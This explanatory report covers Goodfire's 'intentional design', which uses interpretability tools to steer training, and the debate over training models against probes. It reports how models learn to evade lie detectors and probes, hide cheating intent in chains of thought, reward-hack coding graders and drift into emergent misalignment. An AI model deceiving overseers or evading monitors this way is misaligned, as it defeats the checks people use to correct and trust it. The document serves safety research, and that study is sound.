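# Governing intentional design: safeguards and risks when a company sells tools that steer what AI models learn

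## What is intentional design, and what can it change in a model?

Intentional design is the use of interpretability tools during training to select what an AI model learns from each piece of data. Interpretability is the study of what goes on inside a neural network, together with the tools that put it in human terms. The name "intentional design" comes from Goodfire, a company that sells such tools and services. Its chief scientist, Thomas McGrath, set out the idea in a February 2026 essay, *Intentionally designing the future of AI*. He and the company's chief technology officer, Dan Balsam, then explained it in plainer terms in a podcast interview, Cognitive Revolution's *Don't Fight Backprop*. The interview came shortly after investors put $150 million into Goodfire at a valuation of $1.25 billion.

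Interpretability researchers have mostly used their tools to study how finished models work. McGrath wants to use the same tools during training, where they could change the resulting model.

### How a model learns

A large language model is a long calculation. It converts text into numbers, multiplies and adds them layer by layer, and produces a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The calculation uses billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. The intermediate results, which differ from one text to the next, are called activations.

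Training changes a model's weights. The developer runs a text through the model and compares its predictions with the tokens that actually come next. A formula called the loss turns this comparison into a single number, which is high when the model gave the right token a low probability. Backpropagation then works backwards through the layers and calculates whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower the loss. Together, these results form the gradient, which determines the direction in which training changes the weights. The weights move a tiny step in that direction, and the process, called gradient descent, repeats with new examples an enormous number of times. At no point does anyone specify that the model should learn arithmetic, honesty or anything else.

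Most of that repetition happens in pretraining, on bulk text. Post-training then shapes the model's behaviour and character. One common method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, one marked as better, and trains the model to make that answer more likely relative to the other.

Activations look like noise to a human, but researchers have found patterns in them, called features, that correspond to recognisable concepts. The activations at one point in the network can be pictured as an arrow in a space of thousands of dimensions, and a feature as a direction in that space. The more the arrow points in that direction, the more strongly the concept is present. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites the activations as a short list of features from a large dictionary. A language model can then label each feature based on the texts that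 activate it. A probe is a small classifier trained to read just one property, such as a likely falsehood, from the activations.

### Why trial and error is not enough

Without such tools, developers train a model, test it, adjust the data in a way they hope will help, and train again. McGrath grants that scaling laws predict the overall course of training fairly well, but nobody can predict in any detail what a run will produce until it finishes. He writes that training is an open loop, in control engineering terms, and he wants to close it.

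Testing a model after training can miss problems because people test only for what they have thought of. The standard example is emergent misalignment, in which narrow training produces broadly bad behaviour. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) recounts the original finding. Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o further on nothing but insecure code, and the model began giving harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, such as suggesting violence as a way to make quick cash. A developer checking that dataset would have been looking for bad code and would have had little reason to test the model's answers on other subjects.

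To test how common this effect is, Domingues and colleagues trained eight open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) on thirteen datasets known to cause it. They then measured eight kinds of bad behaviour on prompts outside the training subject. Their score is the increase in misbehaviour as a share of the largest increase possible. If a model misbehaved on 20% of prompts before training and 60% after, the rate rose 40 points out of a possible 80, for a score of 0.5. Average scores ranged from 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B to 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B. Both extremes should be read with caution, because the Ministral model also lost general ability, which can look like misbehaviour, and the training method reached fewer parts of the Qwen model than of the others. Each combination of model and dataset also had only one training run.

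In their results, insecure code scored an average of 0.00 across the eight models on the eight questions that most studies use, but the more detailed benchmark measured a shift of 0.18 in discrimination. A developer who ran only those eight questions would have missed that shift.

Researchers still dispute both the explanation and the size of the problem. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, reproduced the effect but found it highly sensitive to superficial properties of the training data. The quick recovery reported in earlier work largely vanished once they controlled for answer length. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) goes further and argues that developers can avoid the effect by choosing a suitable learning rate, monitoring intermediate versions of the model, and stopping training early. This takes far less computation than reading gradients. It worked less well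 for training on reckless medical advice, where the misalignment appeared early and could not be separated from learning the task. A method that selects among lessons would be especially useful there, but it may not find two separable lessons to choose between.

One result does suggest that looking inside a model before training can reveal something about what it will learn. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's activations on the test prompts, recorded before the narrow training, could be used to predict how well aligned its answers would be afterwards.

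### Arithmetic in pirate-speak

In McGrath's example, a developer wants only to improve a model's arithmetic and trains it on many texts in which someone does basic arithmetic while talking like a pirate. The model gets better at arithmetic, but it also learns to talk like a pirate all the time.

In the proposed procedure, a tool breaks the update into labelled parts, a person or an automated system decides which parts to keep, and an algorithm alters training to match.

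For the first step, Goodfire uses a sparse autoencoder. On its way back through the network, backpropagation calculates how the loss pushes on the activations at each token, and this push is itself an arrow in the same space as the features. So one can ask how far the push lines up with each feature. For a feature *f* the score is

score(*f*) = average over tokens *t* of *a*(*f*, *t*) × (*d*(*f*) · *g*(*t*))

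where *d*(*f*) is the feature's direction, *g*(*t*) is the push at token *t*, and *a*(*f*, *t*) is how active the feature is there. The dot stands for the inner product, which is large when two arrows point the same way and zero when they are at right angles. Sorting the features by score gives something like a menu of what this text would teach. The pirate features and the arithmetic features appear on it, and so do some that nobody would have guessed, such as transitional phrases beginning with "So" and encouraging language.

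The second step looks trivial here, since it only means keeping the arithmetic and dropping the pirate part. The third step is hard because the obvious method does not work.

The obvious way is to delete the pirate part of the push. If *d* is the pirate direction, scaled to length one, then replace *g* with *g* − (*g* · *d*)*d*. What remains has no pirate component at all, at least at that point in the network. But the loss has not changed. The training text is still full of "arr", the model still pays a penalty whenever it gives "arr" a low probability, and any other change that lowers the penalty remains open. As McGrath explained to Cognitive Revolution, components that support talking like a pirate sit all over the model, so if you block the gradient halfway through, training simply uses a later layer. He calls this fighting backprop, and thinks gradient descent always wins the fight.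 (He offers this as a lesson from experience and gives no measurements for the pirate case.)

To avoid fighting backprop, developers change the training setup so that learning an unwanted behavior no longer lowers the loss. One clear example is inoculation prompting, a technique from other researchers. Developers instruct the model in its training prompts to show the unwanted behavior, such as talking like a pirate, and remove the instruction after training.

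This counterintuitive method can work because of how the training loss is calculated. Each token pushes the model's output in proportion to one minus the probability the model already gave that token. Without the instruction, the model might give "arr" a 5% chance, so the push is proportional to 0.95 and training strongly shifts the model toward pirate talk. With the instruction, the model gives "arr" perhaps 95%, so the push is proportional to only 0.05. The model then learns very little about talking like a pirate, but it learns as much as before from the sums, because the instruction doesn't make them easier.

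McGrath points out that inoculation prompting is still open-loop, because it adds the same instruction to every example whether or not it is relevant. Intentional design is supposed to combine this kind of intervention with the menu, so that the treatment fits the example. In the essay, McGrath asserts that algorithms for this exist but does not spell out the one for the pirate. In the interview, he gave both commercial and safety reasons for the company's reticence.

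McGrath acknowledges that ordinary methods could also remove the pirate style, such as writing the same solutions in plain English or running DPO on pairs of pirate and non-pirate answers. He claims that the new method needs no extra data and works example by example, inside the training loop.

### Letting a language model choose

Nobody can read a menu for every one of millions of examples, so McGrath proposes having a language model read them. In the simple version, a user types a complaint ("I wish you would stop talking like a pirate"), the tool matches it to the labelled features, and training drops or reverses the corresponding changes. Such a complaint would carry much more information than the usual feedback in post-training, which is reduced to one number per answer.

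In the ambitious version, a language model assesses what each training example would teach, without waiting for a user to complain. It is given a constitution, a written statement of the values and conduct the developer intends, and selects what the trained model should generalise from each example and what it should discard. McGrath describes this as "giving gradient descent a choice". He distinguishes it from Constitutional AI, an existing method that uses written principles only as an outside source of training signal, because here the constitution would govern backpropagation itself.

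The essay reports no experiment with such a judge. For one to work, the labels must describe what the features actually do and stay accurate as training changes the model. The judge must predict from a list of labels that a harmless-looking lesson will have bad effects, which people failed to do in cases like insecure code. The selection algorithm must then carry out the judge's decision without triggering the evasion that defeats simple deletion.

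### The methods it builds on

McGrath names several earlier techniques as inspiration. Concept ablation fine-tuning, which Casademunt and colleagues proposed in 2025, removes a concept's representation from the model's activations during training. Unlike deleting part of the gradient, this forces the model to make its predictions without the concept. Preventative steering, from Chen and colleagues in the same year, instead adds the unwanted trait's direction to the activations during training. It works like inoculation prompting, but uses activations instead of words. Because the trait is already supplied, the weights need to change little to produce it, and the developer stops adding the direction after training.

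Gradient routing controls which part of a network learns from which data. In *Gradient Routing*, Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) apply a data-dependent mask to the gradient, so that chosen tokens update only a chosen region. In their largest language-model test, with 0.7 billion weights, they sent the updates for 20 virology-related tokens to a small block of the network, then deleted the block. This badly damaged the model on every kind of text, so they repaired it with a little ordinary training. They then tried to restore its knowledge of virology by retraining on two examples. At the end, the loss was 0.182 higher than at the start on hazardous-biology text, against 0.032 higher on general text. The gap remained even when they excluded the 20 routed tokens from the calculation, so the block had learned more of the subject than they had labelled. But the method is sensitive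 to its settings, and they used routing from the start of training, which doesn't help someone who wants to adapt an existing model.

A team largely from Goodfire has since put several of these techniques into one mathematical frame and tested them under more realistic conditions. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, start from a known result about training on rewards. If π₀ is the starting model, *r* the reward for answer *y* to prompt *x*, and β a number that sets how tightly training holds the model to its starting point, then the ideal trained model is

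π\*(*y*|*x*) ∝ π₀(*y*|*x*) × exp(*r*(*x*, *y*)/β)

Training makes each answer more or less likely according to its reward. Suppose the reward is the sum of two parts, one for correct arithmetic and one for pirate talk. Each part then adds its own term to the logarithm of the answer's probability, so a developer can cancel one term without changing the other. Steering and inoculation do this by changing the model temporarily. Data filtering removes the examples that contribute the term. Reward shaping is the most direct method. It measures how strongly the answer expresses a concept, such as pirate talk, multiplies that by a chosen strength λ, and subtracts the result from the reward. Adding the result instead amplifies the concept.

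All of this assumes that the parts are independent of one another, which is where the trouble starts in practice.

### Predictive Data Debugging

On June 11, 2026 Goodfire released the applied version of this work, which it is building into its commercial platform, Silico. In the announcement, *Predictive Data Debugging*, Goodfire says it can predict, before training, which behaviours preference training will strengthen or weaken. The main test case was Dolci, a set of about 260,000 preference pairs used to train the Olmo models. Ai2, the institute that makes Olmo, publishes its training pipeline, so Goodfire could change one component and compare the result with the official versions.

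The method runs the preferred and the rejected answers through a model and records which features each one activates. It groups features that tend to appear together into concepts, and groups examples by topic. For each pairing of a topic with a concept, it measures how much more the concept appears in that topic's preferred answers than in its rejected ones, and subtracts the same difference for the rest of the dataset. Without the subtraction, preferred answers would seem to promote many concepts only because they tend to be longer. The method uses the strongest pairings as its predictions.

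Bhalla and colleagues report an R² of 0.9 for predictions of broad changes, meaning that the predictions accounted for about nine tenths of the variation in what changed. The figure was 0.58 for predictions tied to a particular kind of prompt. The announcement features only the 0.9. The lower figure matters because the surprises a developer most needs to hear about tend to be specific to one kind of prompt, in clusters that often make up around 0.1% of the data, or some 260 pairs.

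Training on Dolci also had surprising effects. Models learned to comply with harmful requests that they had previously refused, often when the request was framed as fiction. They also learned to supply links, almost all of them invented, on sensitive subjects, and to flatter users who asked pseudo-profound questions about physics. One cluster rewarded vivid stories about characters whose flatulence kills fish, which developers would probably not think to test for.

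The researchers were less consistent at fixing these behaviors than at finding them. When they planted a trait themselves, such as a habit of bringing up goblins, most of their interventions suppressed it well. Reward shaping fairly consistently increased refusals of harmful requests in four models of 7 to 70 billion weights, without making the models much more hesitant about harmless requests. An earlier Goodfire experiment, *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, had dealt with a similar problem in OLMo 2 7B more simply, by using a probe to find the responsible examples, removing them and retraining.

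Other results were worse. Inoculation prompting gave no consistent improvement on harmful requests, and the team dropped it from that test. When they steered activations on the preferred answers, the steering direction lost some of its effect in the trained model, and they think it plausible that training bypassed the intervention. Steering on the rejected answers worked better, which is consistent with the explaining-away idea. Targeting one formatting habit, such as bold text, usually changed others too, such as emojis and tables.

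They also tried to fix four behaviours that appear only with certain prompts: the invented links, the physics flattery, the questionable fan fiction, and the ability to recognise which benchmark a question came from. All four fell on average, but only the drop in invented links was statistically significant. Filtering out the fan fiction did not stop the model from learning to write more of it.

### From traits to values

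Goodfire can change a behaviour with some confidence when it is broad, well represented in the data and easy to distinguish from similar behaviours. Bhalla and colleagues, for example, could increase playfulness almost as much as they wanted, though the model's general ability fell at a roughly steady rate as they did so. McGrath similarly writes that current techniques shape relatively simple behaviours, and that broad traits such as helpfulness, verbosity or caution are comparatively easy. The company's early work on reducing made-up facts, which takes its reward from a probe on a frozen copy of the model, also targets a behaviour of this kind.

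The much larger long-term aim is to specify complex behaviour in natural language and have training reliably produce it. Like the four prompt-specific fixes, values are hard because they combine concepts. A developer who wants less flattery wants the model to stop deferring to a user's false claims while staying polite and still agreeing when the user is right. Subtracting a "sycophancy" direction does not express that combination. When Bhalla and colleagues pushed against sycophancy in general, it stayed roughly where it had been before preference training, however hard they pushed, and eventually the model got worse at everything else.

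The tools also have gaps. Many concepts do not lie along single directions. Models tend to arrange the days of the week in roughly a circle, for example, and McGrath notes that a correction that reaches only Monday does little good if one must then wait for Tuesday to appear in the data. Researchers have so far done little work on interpreting long chains of actions, which matter more and more in current training. McGrath expects progress on these problems, and he may be right, but using a constitution to direct backpropagation is still a research programme.

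Both men from Goodfire told Cognitive Revolution that developers should not yet use these methods to align frontier models, and Balsam would not recommend them at present for making a model less deceptive. He suggested that reducing made-up facts is a safer way to practise, because researchers can check the results carefully and little is at stake if the method goes wrong.

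## Does training on a model's internals spoil the tools used to check it?

In its work on made-up facts, Goodfire rewards a model according to what a probe reads in its activations. Developers also want to use probes to check whether a finished model lies or conceals its aims. Critics object that these uses conflict, because once a model has learned to produce good probe readings, those readings may no longer show that it behaves well.

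### The most forbidden technique

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of advanced AI, warned in his 2022 essay *AGI Ruin* that "optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability." Zvi Mowshowitz (2025) turned this warning into a rule in *The Most Forbidden Technique*. He argues that developers should train only on a model's output, never on the method that produced it or the technique used to examine that method, because people need that technique to find out when a model is misbehaving.

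Suppose a model lies in 100 of every 1,000 answers and a detector catches 90 of those lies. The developer penalises every answer that sets it off, and after some training the detector almost never goes off. The model may have stopped lying, or it may lie as often as before but only in ways the detector misses. The detector gives the same reading in both cases, so the developer can no longer use it to tell whether the model is honest.

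Training on answers carries a similar risk, since a model can learn to give answers that look good to whoever grades them. But a developer who trains only on answers can still check the chain of thought (the reasoning that many models write out before they answer) and the activations. Critics of training on internals point out that there is nothing deeper than the activations to check. If training has disguised those too, the developer has to hope that some other tool can still read them.

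The best-known evidence for the rule comes from chains of thought. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI researchers found in 2025 that penalizing bad chains of thought helped at first, but with more training the model kept cheating on coding tasks and hid its intent. Mitrani, sassanb and colleagues report in *Learned Chain-of-Thought Obfuscation Generalises to Unseen Tasks* that concealment learned this way can carry over to tasks that weren't in the model's training.

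The rule is hard to follow. Mowshowitz himself points out that a developer who uses a monitor to find a flaw in the training setup, and then fixes the flaw, has let the monitor influence the model a little. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* (2026) reports that training on outputs alone can also make chains of thought less revealing, because a model that learns to write safe-looking answers may start to write safe-looking reasoning as well. So even a developer who trains only on X can damage T, and the practical question is how much damage a given method does.

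Results about chains of thought may not carry over to probes. If a probe stops working, a researcher can train a new one on the finished model to see whether the information is still there, whereas reading a chain of thought more carefully won't reveal reasoning that has moved out of it. A researcher at Aether, an AI safety group, draws this contrast in a literature review, *The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden* (2026).

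### What the gradient passes through

A lot depends on how the probe enters the training. The crudest method adds its reading to the loss. If *h* stands for the activations, *p*(*h*) for the probe's estimate that a statement is false, and λ for the size of the penalty, then

loss = ordinary loss + λ × *p*(*h*)

Backpropagation now works back through the probe as well as the model. For each weight θ it calculates

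∂*p*/∂θ = (∂*p*/∂*h*) × (∂*h*/∂θ)

which is how much a small change in that weight would change the reading. Training then moves the weights so as to lower the reading, whether or not the statement becomes any truer. McGrath agrees with the critics about this method. In the Goodfire essay he writes that the probe will lose its effectiveness and the underlying behaviour will stay.

Reinforcement learning uses the reading less directly. The model writes an answer *y*, the probe helps to give it a score, and training makes the answer more likely if it scored above average and less likely if it scored below:

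change in θ ∝ (score of *y* − average score) × ∂ log π(*y*)/∂θ

Here π(*y*) is the probability the model gives to the answer. The score enters as a plain number, so the formula contains no information about how to write the same answer with different activations. But training will still reinforce any answer that scores well, including a false one that the probe misjudged.

As a further precaution, Goodfire runs the probe on a frozen copy of the original model. The copy processes the trained model's answer, and the probe reads the copy's activations. Since the copy never changes, its activations depend only on the text. The trained model cannot raise its score by rearranging its own activations, but it can still do so by writing something different, which may be true or may be a falsehood that the probe fails to detect.

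### Features as Rewards

Goodfire's main evidence that this works is an experiment on Gemma-3-12B-IT, an open-weight Google model with 12 billion weights. In *Features as Rewards* (2026), Prasad, Watts and colleagues asked it questions that needed long factual answers, drawn from a set of about 20,000 on subjects such as biology, law and history. One probe marked each stretch of text that made a checkable claim, and another estimated the chance that the claim was made up. When that chance was high, the model received the claim again in a separate context and had to maintain, retract or correct it.

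Two more probes grade the result, one for retractions and one for corrections. The reward is the probe's grade multiplied by scores for legibility and staying on topic. All four probes were trained on labels from Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger Google model that used web search to check the claims. Prasad and colleagues spent about $3,818 on rewards for the first 300 training steps and estimate that using Gemini instead of the trained probes would have cost $344,064.

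The trained model, running together with its probes, produced 58% fewer hallucinations (made-up facts) than the original. Ten of the 58 points come from the model itself, which made fewer errors even without the probes. Another 35 come from inserting repairs into an answer while the model is still writing it, which seems to make errors less likely in the rest of the answer. The other 13 come from repairs that resolved an error. The original model, with no extra training, produced around 31% fewer hallucinations when the probes flagged its errors and its own repairs were inserted into the text, so roughly half of the reduction did not require training.

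A model trained using probes might become more accurate, or it might only learn to score well on the probes. Prasad and colleagues had Gemini check the final answers, so the 58% figure does not depend on the probes' scores. They also ruled out the
easiest way to improve the score without becoming more accurate, which is to make fewer claims. The trained model made 63.4 checkable claims per answer, against 63.6 before. In a blind comparison of 1,000 pairs of answers, Gemini rated the trained model's answer better 50.9% of the time. Scores on standard tests barely moved, apart from a two-point drop on the general-knowledge test MMLU. However, Gemini had also labelled the data used to train the probes, so any mistake it makes consistently would go unnoticed unless the team's manual checks caught it.

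Goodfire's second claim for the method, which matters more for the forbidden-technique argument, is that developers can keep using the probe as a monitor after training. McGrath calls this surprising. But training put pressure on only two of the experiment's four probes, and the probes that detect hallucinations supplied no reward. On the trained model's own activations, 85% of the claims they flagged were hallucinations, and they caught 56% of all hallucinations. (With repairs kept out of the text, the figures were 88% and 61%.) It is encouraging that these probes still worked, because they detect something closely related to what the training rewarded, but this does not show that a probe keeps working when it supplies the reward.

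The training targeted the probes that grade repairs, and there is less evidence about them. Prasad and colleagues used these probes to pick the best of 32 repairs, with the probes reading activations from either the original model or the trained one. The success rate was essentially the same in both cases. This result comes from a single training run, and it tests only whether the probes still rank repairs similarly, not whether each reading still means what it used to.

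The team concludes that, in this case, learning the behaviour was easier for the model than evading the probe, but that more training might change this. According to the Aether review, Goodfire announced in July 2026 that it had reproduced the method on its Silico platform. Goodfire invented the method and now sells the platform, so its result is weaker evidence than an independent replication would be.

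### When the best-paid answer is a lie

Hallucination is a favourable test case because a model can usually earn the reward honestly, by giving information it has learned and saying when it lacks an answer. Cundy and Gleave (2025) chose a much less favourable case in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*. They built a dataset of 65,000 conversations, each with a truthful and a deceptive answer. In one, an app has recommended unsuitable content to children, and the company's finance chief asks whether anything unusual happened recently. The truthful answer describes the incident, and the deceptive one denies it.

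Cundy and Gleave trained a lie detector on 5% of the examples, using activations from the middle of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model with 8 billion weights. Simulated graders then used the detector to compare the remaining answers. A truthful answer scored 1 point, a lie the detector caught scored −1, and a lie it missed scored 2, so the graders preferred an undetected lie to the truth about 73% of the time. This setup was meant to reflect a real problem, which is that people who grade AI answers sometimes prefer a pleasing falsehood when they can't tell that it is false.

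How often the trained model lied depended heavily on the share of lies the detector caught. In one run, the detector caught 95% of lies and the model lied in 8% of its answers. In another, the detector caught 57% and the model lied in 93%. The rate of lying jumped above 85% once the detector caught fewer than about three quarters of lies.

Those figures are for GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning in which the model tries several answers to each prompt and training reinforces the ones that score best. DPO instead trains the model on pairs of answers written in advance, so the model has little chance to discover which lies score well. Under DPO, the rate of lying stayed below 25% for detectors of realistic accuracy and rose only gradually as accuracy fell.

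The strength of the anchor to the original model (β, introduced earlier) also mattered. When the detector caught about 70% of lies, a strong anchor brought lying down towards zero, but with a weak anchor about 90% of the answers were lies that the detector missed. The anchor mattered much less when the detector caught about 91% of lies.

The detector in this experiment resembled Goodfire's frozen probe in three ways. Cundy and Gleave used it only to label examples, so no gradient passed through it. They did not retrain it, and they applied it to the original model's activations even when they tested the finished models. Many of their models still learned to evade it. Freezing the probe and keeping gradients out of it is therefore not enough when undetected misbehaviour is rewarded more than honesty and the probe misses much of that misbehaviour.

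The detector was still somewhat useful, though. Many of the lies it missed still scored as more suspicious than truthful answers, so a stricter threshold would have caught a good number of them, but with more false alarms.

### Honest alternatives, accuracy and pressure

*RL-Obfuscation*, which the Aether review describes, helps to separate these influences. Gupta and Jenner rewarded models for harmful answers that got past a probe, so the models could earn the reward only by evading it. Some kinds of probe failed, but those that combined information from the whole answer kept working. When Gupta and Jenner then fed identical text through the original and trained models, about 30% of the evasion remained, which must have come from changes in the activations. Reinforcement learning can evidently change a model's representations in ways that defeat a probe, even though no gradient passes through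 the probe. A frozen copy protects the reward from this, but it does not help someone who later wants to run the same probe on the trained model.

Another experiment in the review ended better. Ariaw and colleagues, in *Steering RL Training*, trained a model on programming problems and gave it access to the code that graded its work, which made cheating easy. A penalty based on a probe with only about 80% accuracy eliminated the cheating in every run. It worked better than a monitor that was given the right answer but that the researchers had deliberately made wrong 10% of the time. They suspect that the probe detected early signs of cheating. A minority of runs still showed signs of evasion, but the result suggests that what a detector picks up, and when, may matter as well as its accuracy.

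In theory, retraining the probe as the model trains should make the model harder to check than keeping the probe frozen, but the evidence does not clearly support this. A model that has learned to get past a frozen probe may still carry the information in a form that a new probe could read. If the developer trains a new probe every hundred steps and penalises the model again each time, the model should become harder for any probe to read. FAR.AI, which ran the lie-detector experiment, also produced *The Obfuscation Atlas* (Taufeeque et al., 2026). According to the Aether review, *The Obfuscation Atlas* found that larger penalties and tighter anchoring made honest models more likely, while retraining the probe made little difference.

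People in this debate often warn against "strong pressure", which can mean either a large penalty for getting caught or long training. These may well have opposite effects. A large penalty makes risky lies less attractive compared with the truth, while long training gives the model more chances to find a lie that escapes detection.

### The case for doing the research

Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, defended this line of work after the criticism of Goodfire in early 2026. He helped develop concept ablation fine-tuning, one of the methods that inspired intentional design, so he is not a neutral party. He finds it odd to treat the subject as taboo when safety researchers at several organisations already work on it.

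His main argument is that a model's internals may show things that its behaviour cannot. A developer would like to reward a model for doing the right thing for the right reason, but two models can give identical answers for different reasons. One may be honest, and the other may behave well only because it has recognised a test. Reading the internals might let the developer reward only the honest model, which is impossible when grading the answers alone.

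Nanda also thinks that critics hold this kind of training to an unusually strict standard. All training rewards some imperfect stand-in for what the developer wants. He says that people currently consider it fine to train on behaviour and bad to train on the chain of thought, and that hardly anyone bothers with training on internals. He sees no reason in principle to rule it out. A commenter on his post gave the example of reward models, which developers have long used to score answers. These are often little more than a probe on a language model's last layer, and using them does not seem to have ruined interpretability.

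His account of when such training should work is close to McGrath's advice not to fight backprop. If a model can do well only by breaking the developer's intervention, the intervention has to be extremely robust. If the model can also do well by learning what the developer wanted, the intervention only has to be harder to break than the wanted behavior is to learn. This fits the experiments fairly well. Gemma could earn its reward honestly, while Gupta and Jenner's models could not. In Cundy and Gleave's experiment, the model could be honest, but honesty earned less reward than an undetected lie.

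Nanda worries most about methods that keep retraining the probe, although he expects retraining to make them more effective. He suspects that training a model to write tidier code would harm safety checks much less than training it to seem safe. He says he doesn't know whether a new probe would work on a model trained against a frozen probe, or whether it would be good on balance for developers to use these methods on frontier models.

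He also says that interpretability may not yet be good enough to serve as a final check, since there is no lie detector he trusts. If so, training on internals puts less at risk today than critics fear, but nobody has a reliable way to tell whether the training has gone wrong.

### Who has to prove what

Some of Nanda's critics accept most of this but still object because they expect developers to misuse the results. They predict that if a method reduces cheating and nobody has shown that it causes concealment, developers will use it and assume that all is well. That puts the burden of proof on the people who worry about harm, when it should be on the people who want to use the method. Nanda had been somewhat reassured that such methods would be awkward to fit into a frontier developer's training system, but another participant in the discussion thought the work would take a few days at most.

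The history of chains of thought gives the critics some support. In *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, describes technical errors that exposed the chains of thought of Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 to the training signal. One error went unnoticed for a long time. Opus 4's chains of thought were also exposed, apparently because Anthropic had not decided whether to avoid such training. These exposures came from mistakes and confusion more than from a decision to carry on until someone proved harm. Still, if a developer can do this by accident, a norm against it offers limited protection. The norm is also mild. In its *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, asks developers only to prefer, all else equal, not to train chains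 of thought to "look nice".

Defenders reply that outsiders could test Goodfire's methods for concealment if Goodfire has not. They add that finding concealment would not be enough to condemn a method, because a critic would also have to show that the method fails at its purpose or breaks a tool that people need. That need was easier to show for chains of thought, which anyone can read and which have already exposed a lot of cheating. Probes have so far been useful mainly for catching misuse.

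This reply works for published methods, which anyone can try on an open-weight model, but not for private methods or training runs that outsiders can't inspect. McGrath has kept some of Goodfire's algorithms private. He accepts the burden of proof in principle, and writes in the Goodfire essay that every proposed way of keeping interpretability valid as a check is still hypothetical and would need extensive testing before it was used in a frontier training run. He also warns that condemning an approach too early would prevent people from finding out whether it could work.

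*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* (2026) tentatively argues that developers should be more open to training on imperfect signs of good behaviour, because this can produce good behaviour, even though it also pushes partly towards hidden misbehaviour. People who accept that both effects exist can still disagree about what to do, because they disagree about which is larger. Only measurements for a particular method and model can settle that.

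### Conditional defences

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who draws on neuroscience, accepts the objection for language models in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (2026). He calls the straightforward version of such training almost certainly a very bad idea for them, unless interpretability someday becomes thorough enough to detect any bad thought. But he thinks a different kind of AI could avoid the problem, because the human brain seems to.

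His example is compassion. People feel bad when they believe a friend is suffering, even if the friend is too far away to see. So the brain's reward system must respond to something in the brain's own picture of the world, which makes the reward system a kind of interpretability tool that feeds into training. Yet people don't usually escape the feeling by losing track of how their friends are.

Byrnes explains this by separating beliefs from desires. In his simplified picture, beliefs improve by predicting what will happen, and desires change in response to reward. The reward system uses the beliefs as input but does not directly alter them. A painful thought may change what someone wants, but the pain doesn't directly change the belief behind the thought. Language models lack this division because the same training changes the same weights for both beliefs and desires.

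About a week after his first comments on Goodfire, Byrnes added a correction that weakens the argument. Suppose the system already has two deceptive plans, and only one sets off the alarm. If the system happens to try the other, it will get a reward and try that plan more often. Because of the separation, reward doesn't directly create plans that don't set off the alarm, but it will strengthen any that arise. Byrnes still considers the design much less obviously doomed than the language-model version. He also grants that human sympathy is less dependable than it looks in theory.

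A commenter on Byrnes's post suggested building this separation into a language model with gradient routing, which could send the reward's updates only to the parts of a network that hold desires. The commenter conceded that such parts may not exist, and that it isn't clear how to create them without making the model less capable. Byrnes's argument therefore gives Goodfire's present methods little support, because it concerns a kind of system that nobody at the company claims to have.

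*Don't you mean the most conditionally forbidden technique* proposes a rule that would be easier to apply today. Developers would train on internals only at the very end, with no capabilities training during or after that step. They would run their safety tests on the version from before that step and trust the final model no more than the earlier one. This protects the tests, but it conflicts with McGrath's plan to steer what a model learns from each example throughout training.

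### How far the results reach

These experiments show that, at least in models of around 10 billion weights, training on internals doesn't always teach a model to hide, and a frozen detector with no gradient passing through it doesn't guarantee honesty. Gemma, with 12 billion weights, made fewer factual errors after training, by a measure that did not depend on the probes. Cundy and Gleave's 8-billion-weight Llama, trained with a frozen detector, often learned to lie in ways the detector missed.

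Neither result necessarily holds for frontier models, which are far larger. Cundy and Gleave also trained models with 1 and 3 billion weights and found no clear trend with size. They see reasons for a trend in either direction. Lie detectors that read activations become more accurate in larger models, which should favour honesty. But larger models also learn from fewer examples, so they might pick up on the rare lies that even a good detector misses. Developers who train reasoning models also now anchor them less and less to the original model, and that anchoring helped keep the small models honest. The OpenAI result comes from frontier models, but it concerns chains of thought, not activations.

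The subject of Goodfire's experiment matters as much as its size. The experiment dealt with factual mistakes, which a model has no particular reason to protect. A model that deliberately deceived its developers would be a harder case, and developers would most need a working probe then.

None of these experiments tested the most distinctive part of intentional design, which is choosing which labelled parts of an update to keep. McGrath reports in the Goodfire essay that training has not yet bypassed some of the company's methods for modifying gradients, but he gives no figures there. Critics suspect that choosing among labelled parts will only push unwanted lessons into parts that are mislabelled or unlabelled. Testing this would require training a model this way and then looking for the rejected behaviour with a tool that was not used in the selection.

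## Can the tools for checking a model be kept separate from the tools for training it?

Researchers use the term "held-out detector" for a checking tool that is kept out of training. The best-known proposal to use interpretability this way comes from Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), he hopes for something like an MRI scan for AI, with a high chance of revealing many kinds of fault, including tendencies to lie or seek power. Developers would train a model by the usual methods and then scan it to see whether the training had worked, much as a doctor rescans a patient to see whether a drug is working. McGrath, who commented on a draft of the essay, proposes trying to keep this check while also using interpretability in training.

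### The test-set proposal

Amodei takes the idea from ordinary machine learning, where developers divide their data into a training set and a test set. A model that has trained on the test questions can memorise the answers, so a high score no longer shows how it would do on new questions. In his version, methods such as training on human ratings and Constitutional AI correspond to the training set, and interpretability to the test set.

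He concludes that developers should be very hesitant to train production models directly on the output of interpretability tools, because the tools then stop being an independent test of the model. He also says developers should avoid consulting the test too often during one training run, because every change they make in response passes a little information about the test into the training.

Amodei expects repeatedly consulting a detector to do damage much more slowly than training on it directly, and arithmetic supports him. A pass-or-fail verdict carries at most one bit of information, so ten verdicts can single out at most one model from 1,024. A developer who trains on the detector's scores gets feedback on every example.

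### What a pass is worth

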